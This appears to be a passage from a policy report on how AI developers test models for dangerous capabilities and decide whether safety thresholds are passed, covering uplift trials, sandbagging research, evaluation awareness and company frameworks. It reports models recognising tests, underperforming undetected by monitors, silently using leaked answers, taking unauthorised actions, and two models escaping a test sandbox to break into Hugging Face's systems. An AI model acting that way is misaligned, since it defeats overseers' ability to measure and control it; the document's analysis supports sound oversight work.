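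Four people with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The researchers had expected about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few successes, they could not measure the difference precisely, so the result does not show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

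The group with access to the models had better partial results. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

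Developers' own trials are usually smaller and stop at a written plan, without testing whether participants could carry it out in a laboratory. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

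Amazon's trial asked non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned without the model and used it to revise their plans the next day, a second never used it, and a third had it from the start. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in the other fields as equivalent to an expert's too.

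Developers can easily draw too strong a conclusion from a small trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new model Beam or its rival Kimi K3. The developer acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and that an outlier had affected it, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Failing to find a difference in a small sample cannot establish that conclusion.

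Trials of "uplift" also differ in what they measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions or did computational work, but did no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

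### Elicitation and repeated attempts

A model can fail a test because of obstacles that an attacker could remove. It may refuse to answer, lack a tool it needs, misunderstand a clumsy instruction or stop too early. Elicitation is the work of removing these obstacles, and if evaluators do little of it, their scores will understate what the model can do.

In its automated tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model software tools and time to reason, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It tested several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score among them. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

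In an uplift trial, participants have to elicit the model's capabilities themselves. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work for analysis, and some barely used the models. Hong and colleagues therefore warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. More practised users might have got more help, although heavier users in the trial did no better at growing cells.

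Even with good elicitation, a run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that fails all 20 attempts may still succeed about 14% of the time. At that rate, someone who can try 20 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

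Evaluators can lower the bound by running more attempts, but they need far more than the attacker does. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 20 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, they must establish that the model succeeds on less than about 0.26% of attempts, which takes about 1,170 attempts without a success.

The problem is worst where attempts are quick and success is obvious. An attacker can run a piece of attack software, see that it doesn't work and ask the model for another. In biology, each attempt may take weeks, and a plan that would fail can look just like one that would work.

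Partial scores can show how close a failed attempt came to working, which a simple count of passes and failures would hide. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol by itself five times. Five failures out of five would be consistent with a success rate as high as 45%, but each protocol contained between three and five critical failures, so the evaluators could see that none was close to working.

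### Safety margins and the time between tests

A test can understate a model's ability, and the next model will be better, so a developer needs to act before a score reaches the level it considers dangerous. The safety margin is the gap between the score at which the developer acts and that dangerous level. It has to cover the progress expected before the next test, the extra ability that better elicitation might reveal, and the error in the test.

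Suppose, using invented numbers, that danger begins at a score of 80 and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests every three months, and better elicitation could add 10 points. Leaving aside errors in the test, the developer should act at a score of 55, which is 80 minus 15 points for growth between tests and 10 for better elicitation.

The calculation depends on steady progress. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The same 49-point rise could take a model in the invented example from 40, well below the alarm, to 89 by the next test.

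A test before release may show that the model passed the danger level some time ago. The test still protects the public, but by then employees may have been using the model for weeks, and its weights may have had only the protection meant for a weaker model. The developer can then tighten security, but it cannot recover weights already stolen.

One remedy is to tie testing to the amount of progress, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did with effective compute. Another is to test during training, and Anthropic now evaluates several versions of a model before the final one. OpenAI responded to the jump in its scores by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the company's High level for cyberattack.

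Forecasts based on past progress can miss sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic combines many test results into a single index and plots its models' scores over time. Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line for earlier models, and later models have improved from that higher level at about the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the jump was a one-time event, but it could distinguish this from a lasting acceleration only after testing the later models.

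The most informative tests are also the slowest. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when the models it had tested were no longer the best available. Because expert probing and uplift trials take so long, Anthropic runs them on an early version of a model, and it may skip the uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A result can also go out of date without any new training if somebody builds better tools around the same model.

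### Models that recognise a test

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities in a model that behaves differently during a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The study showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored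 highest.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but a model might not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. What models write in their reasoning gives a lower estimate. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between tests and real use.

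The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The direction of any effect also varies. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words and found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard a situation as a test and behaved well, and others in which it seemed to regard the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action.

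Most of this research concerns how a model chooses to behave, but the greater worry for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In Anthropic's virology trials, participants using Opus 4.6 wrote worse protocols than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, averaging 6.6 critical failures compared with 5.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the trial and underperformed. Anthropic noted that the earlier group had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three. With about ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference.

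*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained two to do worse in tests than they could. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two, using the models' answers, different prompts and measurements of internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

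Training on a single worked example of the test task was enough to restore the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything, but a developer does not need that proof to learn what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution, but caution that the deliberately altered models may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

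Anthropic checks for sandbagging by having another model read a sample of test records. In 800 records from Mythos 5.1, that model found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is good evidence against open or careless underperformance, but weaker evidence against skilled imitation of a less capable model, which the same kind of reading failed to detect in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. However, their models had learned to underperform directly, without the written reasoning that might reveal a real case.

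When a model may recognise a test, researchers with access to its internal activity can also alter that activity so that the model behaves as it would with real users. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition next to each safety result, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

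### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated when models score too highly for it to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic's recent models have exceeded the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It now relies more on its staff's experience with the model, on CoBench and on measures of the company's overall pace, many of which it keeps confidential. Anthropic has acknowledged that losing its most concrete tests made it less confident that the risk from automated research is low.

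A test can stop being useful as a warning well before it is saturated. A score of 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test still leaves room to measure improvement. But Anthropic's threshold for a notable result is the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 4.6 had already scored more than twice that. Every new frontier model now passes the threshold, so it no longer helps to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

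Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. To avoid this, Anthropic uses an unpublished task in which a model designs RNA sequences and evaluators compare the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. But a model can still be trained on tasks similar to a secret one. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, was impressed by its results on one AI research task but thought it plausible that training had specifically prepared Anthropic's models for such tasks.

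Answers can also leak into the test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose files included the solution, and the model used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Such leaks raise scores, while weak elicitation and sandbagging lower them. For a safety decision, an inflated score is less dangerous than a deflated one because it leads to unnecessary precautions. But a developer that knows a test is contaminated has a reason to dismiss a high score that might be genuine.

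### What a failure leaves open

If a model breaks into a well-defended system even once during testing, evaluators know it can do so, provided they have checked that the scoring was sound and the answer had not leaked. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from poor prompts, missing tools, too few attempts or the model holding back. Evaluators can rule out these other explanations one at a time, but they can't test every method that somebody might try after the model's release.

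Developers can leave a conservative margin and add safeguards while they are still in doubt, so that they do not need a test that proves a model safe. Three companies did this for biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for new biological weapons, but still restricted access to some biological research abilities.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on legitimate users. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, with stricter safeguards on the version for the general public, Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin for cyberattacks on that version because the model was more capable. Anthropic says the filters will continue to block some harmless requests. Biologists who need the restricted abilities have to apply for access. When a filter blocks a request, the system may pass the conversation to an older model. Anthropic found that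 this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the older models are less well aligned.

A wide margin also reduces what a developer learns. Anthropic says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has passed that threshold. This saves effort but leaves less evidence for deciding whether the safeguards are still strong enough for the next model.

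The downside of a wide safety margin depends mostly on what the developer has promised to do when a model reaches the threshold. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some users, and the developer can adjust it within days. But if the developer has promised to stop training, a margin wide enough to allow for a jump like the one in OpenAI's cyberattack scores could halt a model that is still far from dangerous, while competitors continue training theirs.

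## Judging whether a model has passed the threshold

A developer can draw one of three conclusions from its tests. It can rule the threshold out, meaning it is confident that the model is safely below it. It can find that the model has passed the threshold. Or it can find that the evidence is too weak to support either conclusion.

When it is unclear whether a model has passed the threshold, the developer's response depends on its policy. A developer that has promised to act only when a model has passed the threshold can continue for as long as the evidence has gaps, whereas one that has promised to act unless it can rule the threshold out must add safeguards. Anthropic had the stricter kind of rule in 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below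 it.

### Who reaches the verdict

OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has passed the threshold, with advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google does not name the bodies responsible for this decision.

Anthropic described its process in more detail when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three teams, responsible for biology, cyberattack and automated research, tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a review that looked for weaknesses in that report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and made the decision.

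The same two people now approve the company's Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish every three to six months. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving a report, but need approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, known as the marginal risk argument. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted reports and flag breaches of the policy anonymously.

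At both companies, the reviewers can object to a decision but cannot block it. The chief executive, who has a say in the decision, is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic first acted on an uncertain verdict in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards against biological and similar weapons without having determined whether the model required them. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need stronger safeguards, but had warned that a model in the near future might.

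In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, company co-founder Jared Kaplan described the worry that the model might enable a novice terrorist to make a far more destructive weapon than they could without it. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky.

Anthropic said it moved early so that it could test and refine the safeguards before it depended on them. It could also remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A developer can act on a doubt more easily when the action is reversible and the product still goes on sale. Anthropic called its decision proactive, although under its own rule it had little choice once it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

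In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy, which had promised a definition by then, was outdated. Even so, without a public definition, outsiders could not check Anthropic's finding that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

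After earlier doubt about whether a model could help make known biological weapons, Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background do so. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the threshold for new biological weapons.

More testing would remove only part of that uncertainty, because a company can measure its model's abilities more precisely and still not know what level of ability is dangerous. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack, which abilities they would need, and how a model's abilities translate into real danger. It attributed this partly to restrictions on access to information.

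### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, it was harder to reach a verdict on automated AI research. Under the threshold then in force, a model would pass if it could do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company had a set of tests for ruling this out. A low score would show that a model couldn't do the job, while a high score would only mean that the model needed closer examination.

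Opus 4.6 scored above most of the marks. It made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set, where the mark was 100. It made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, where the mark was four. It scored 0.61 on a collection of scaled-down research projects, just above the mark of 0.60. It fell short on a few tasks, such as the harder part of writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the checks and needed 90%. Anthropic concluded that the main set of tests could no longer rule out that a model had passed the threshold, and stopped using those tests.

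The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions. It surveyed 16 employees, including some who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher in the employee's own field within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

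Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by saying that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

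METR reviewed this reasoning using unpublished material from Anthropic as well as the published report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, states that one of the five employees never directly answered the question. Anthropic had told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different". After the follow-up, 15 people had in fact put the chance below 50% and one had given no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

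The more serious problem was that the survey's lowest answer, "unlikely", covered every chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought there was a 1% chance. For a threshold linked to catastrophic harm, a 40% chance would be alarming, while a 1% chance would be fairly reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for a chance of less than 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

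METR also thought the survey might have steered people towards lower answers. Its introduction described it to employees as one of the main inputs for deciding on ASL-4, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model, and employees might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but the summaries gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effects on productivity accurately, based on its own experiments with programmers.

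The survey had another limitation that better wording would not have fixed. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then accelerate enormously even though AI had not fully replaced any employee. METR therefore considered it a mistake to treat the absence of full automation as sufficient evidence of low risk.

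METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use in its decision, because that use came after the release.

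Anthropic had other evidence at the time. In its records of internal use, the model failed at many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Employees said that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Several still thought that it had enough raw ability for the job and that its tools held it back. They reported that, with some help, it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day.

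Anthropic had also made the verdict matter less by promising that, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write a sabotage risk report that met the standard for a model past the threshold. A model past the threshold would also have needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic said it made the promise to avoid depending on difficult and subjective assessments of capability.

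In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but thought the system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic disclosed another weakness in the process. Its staff, working under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could have used that access to influence its own assessment. The company found no evidence of such goals and did not think the risk was significant, but warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

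In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was also below the threshold, which by then was doubling the pace of progress or replacing the whole research staff. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, Anthropic was less confident in this verdict than in its verdict on any earlier model. It argued, in part, that a roughly fourfold gain in researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

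The Risk Report of August 2026 reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's most capable models. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to a news report carried by Webull. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

The report also covered an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Axios reported that employees used it heavily for coding and other work (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It scored 62.8% on CoBench, the test of diagnosing past engineering faults, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its researchers to score 85%. Mowshowitz noted that a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Such a capability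 is close to the threshold for entry-level research that Anthropic had dropped in February.

The verdict had changed by 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for information about it. While escaping, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

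OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cyberattack. The company had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it mattered whether the break-in showed that either model was Critical. Nolan (2026) asked several specialists and OpenAI about this for a Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*.

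Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading supported that conclusion because the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

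OpenAI did not answer the question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. In February, critics had already disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its framework in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The two parts of the Critical definition lead to different conclusions. The first requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. Johnson acknowledged that the flaws used in the break-in might not qualify, and that a model might have to show it could take control of a computer at the deepest level. The models also attacked only a few systems, which is hard to call "many."

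The second part, which covers new attack strategies against hardened targets, fits the incident better. It requires a model to plan and carry out the whole attack when given only a general goal, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have argued that the strategy was not new. It could also have argued that the targets were not hardened, but that would have meant admitting to poor security, since an isolated environment built for testing dangerous models ought to be hardened.

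The break-in also provided evidence that a planned test could not, because the models succeeded on someone else's live systems. Judging the models only on scheduled tests would have left out the most realistic evidence available.

### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra, which was still in development and had played no part in the break-in. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. In the same announcement, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it did not mention the unreleased model from July, so the experts' question about that model remained open.

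OpenAI changed its verdict from "cannot rule out" to "passed" on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws were public, OpenAI worried that the model had learned the answers in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these flaws and produced far less text. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

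Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it got past the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control. Johnson had thought the definition might require this deep level of access.

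The new V8 test dealt with the contamination problem, and the two previously unknown flaws were even better evidence, since no training data could have contained them. The published evidence is weaker on the number of systems, because it describes attacks on a few important pieces of software, while the definition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI did not say how many other systems it had tried, or which of the two parts of the definition Astra met.

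In its announcement, OpenAI also paraphrased the definition in a way that makes it easier to meet. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI wrote "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some human help. The company thus resolved the ambiguities in favour of caution. If it had read the definition as broadly in July, it would have been difficult to deny that the unreleased model might be Critical too.

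Of OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, the first is better evidence that the company will report a threshold when doing so is inconvenient. In August, when it said it was unsure whether the model was Critical, it did not yet have all the safeguards in place, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. By the time it declared the model Critical, it had concluded that the safeguards were good enough for a release, which followed on 3 September.

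Future findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability may be harder to trust than this positive finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that when evaluators told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the systems that read its reasoning detecting it. OpenAI had not found the model doing this without being told to. The successful attacks are still good evidence of what Astra can do, but a low score from a model with this ability would be weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

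### What the developer stands to lose

The developer that judges whether its model has passed the threshold bears a much larger share of the cost of a delay than of a disaster, which can affect its judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost the developer $1 billion. If the developer goes ahead and the model is dangerous, the developer loses $10 billion through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, while society as a whole loses $100 billion.

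Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and assume that the delay would prevent the harm. Delaying is worthwhile when the expected loss from going ahead is greater than the cost of the delay:

p × loss > cost of delay

The developer's expected loss from going ahead, p × $10 billion, exceeds the $1 billion cost of delay when p is above 10%. Society's expected loss, p × $100 billion, exceeds that cost when p is above 1%. If p is 5%, the developer expects to lose $0.5 billion by going ahead, which is less than the delay would cost. Society expects to lose $5 billion and would want the delay.

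The exact figures matter less than the developer's share of the harm. If a delay would only halve the chance of harm, the developer's cut-off doubles to 20% and society's to 2%, so the developer's is still ten times higher. A delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the model. If their losses bring society's cost to $3 billion, its cut-off in the original example rises to 3%, still well below the developer's 10%.

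This can affect a verdict even if nobody lies. The evidence rarely gives a precise probability, and a reasonable team might put it anywhere between 5% and 15%. If the company will lose $1 billion by choosing a figure above 10%, it is likely to be more receptive to arguments for a lower one. The survey on Opus 4.6 could not have helped settle whether the probability was above 10%, because every probability from 0% to just under 50% led to the same answer.

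Anthropic has acknowledged that its policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had passed a higher threshold, because passing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI reports that this problem was one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic responded by attaching fewer automatic consequences to its thresholds and promising to publish more about the risks. Its reports since then are consistent with the idea that a company will be franker about risks when admitting them has fewer consequences. It has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and in November it declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. But its models also became much more capable during those months, which could explain both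 changes. And a threshold with fewer automatic consequences may not protect anyone, since its purpose was to make the company stop or add safeguards. GovAI also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Developers can reasonably reply that they know their models best. They can test versions without safeguards, follow a model's progress throughout training and learn from thousands of hours of use by their own staff. An outsider with a few weeks' access before release may miss dangers that employees have already noticed.

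Developers have also declared doubts earlier than pure self-interest would predict. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI for Astra, each before showing that its model had passed the threshold. Anthropic has also publicly corrected an earlier verdict. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company discovered that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

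Mowshowitz thought that both companies had so far made decisions that seemed good about which models to release and when, but he no longer took their thresholds literally. He expected a company to find a way around a threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act if a model seemed dangerous without technically crossing it. He wanted companies to honour their thresholds even when they thought a case should not count, because they are likely to find excuses when rushing to release a model.

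The early declarations are evidence of good faith, but they were not a hard test of it, because neither company had to give up a product. Anthropic could apply its safeguards and release Claude Opus 4 on the same day. OpenAI accepted a delay, but released Astra less than four weeks after announcing its doubts. The developers' greater knowledge is a good reason for them to run the tests and supply the evidence, but it does not follow that they should also have the final word on what the evidence means. METR found the missing survey answer and the 50% problem by working from material that Anthropic had given it.

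## What a passed threshold obliges the developer to do

Once a developer concludes that a model has passed a threshold, the developer's obligations depend on the wording of its safety framework. A framework is a set of public promises rather than a contract, since no other party signs it. It still helps to read one as a contract lawyer would, looking for what the company must do and when, how anyone could tell if it had not, and which clauses excuse it.

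### Six responses, from reporting to stopping

The mildest response is to report the result, which lets other people react but does not make the model safer. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

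A developer can also add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, and eleven described protection for model weights, but some used much weaker wording than others. Amazon wrote that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" to a model past a critical threshold. xAI listed procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit it to using any of them. Anthropic now makes one of the firmer promises, to keep its safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures.

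Restricting access means releasing a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to selected users. OpenAI said in 2023 that limiting a release to trusted parties might reduce the risk enough. When it prepared to release Astra in 2026, it first opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

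METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks go further and set conditions for withholding release. OpenAI's framework leans towards finding a way to release. If its Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, the group can recommend better ones or different conditions of release, and it is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group's listed options don't include cancelling the release, though the chief executive or the board could still do so.

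A developer can also limit internal deployment, so that its own staff cannot use the model freely. Few of the promises cover this.

The strongest response is to stop training. METR found conditions for halting development in eight companies' frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the coding-model developer Magic and the Emirati company G42. It found none in those of Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

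The table shows what seven companies promise about release and further development. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI reflect METR's reading in December 2025.

| | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | From High upwards, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. | At Critical, halts until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. |
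| Anthropic (July 2026) | Keeps its weapons safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. | No promise to halt alone; some commitments apply if competitors do the same. |
| Google (April 2026) | Only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. | Requires security that Google considers adequate, but no safeguards on use. |
| Meta | Has conditions for halting. | Stops if a model reaches critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate. |
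| Microsoft | Has conditions for halting. | Has conditions for halting. |
| Amazon | Has conditions for halting. | No condition for halting. |
| xAI | Has conditions for halting. | No condition for halting. |

METR's count includes any condition for halting, however narrow, and Google's is narrow. Google can keep developing a model that has passed a Critical level without the safeguards required for release, as long as the weights have the recommended security. It can also decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

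### How OpenAI's halting rule changed

Under the 2023 beta framework, if a model was still rated Critical with its safeguards in place, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that a model with Critical abilities would not start a Critical-level task unless explicitly told to.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. Its staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will reach the Critical level for cyberattack within six months, once training finishes. Because of this forecast, the company stops training the model months before the dangerous ability exists, and does not resume until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at High or below. An outside auditor then confirms the result before development can take the model to Critical.

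In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The better reading is that these safeguards must also be working when development resumes, because the same framework says that Critical models require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A company that wanted to restart early could argue that "specified" only requires it to describe the safeguards, but it would then be developing a Critical model without the protection the other passage requires.

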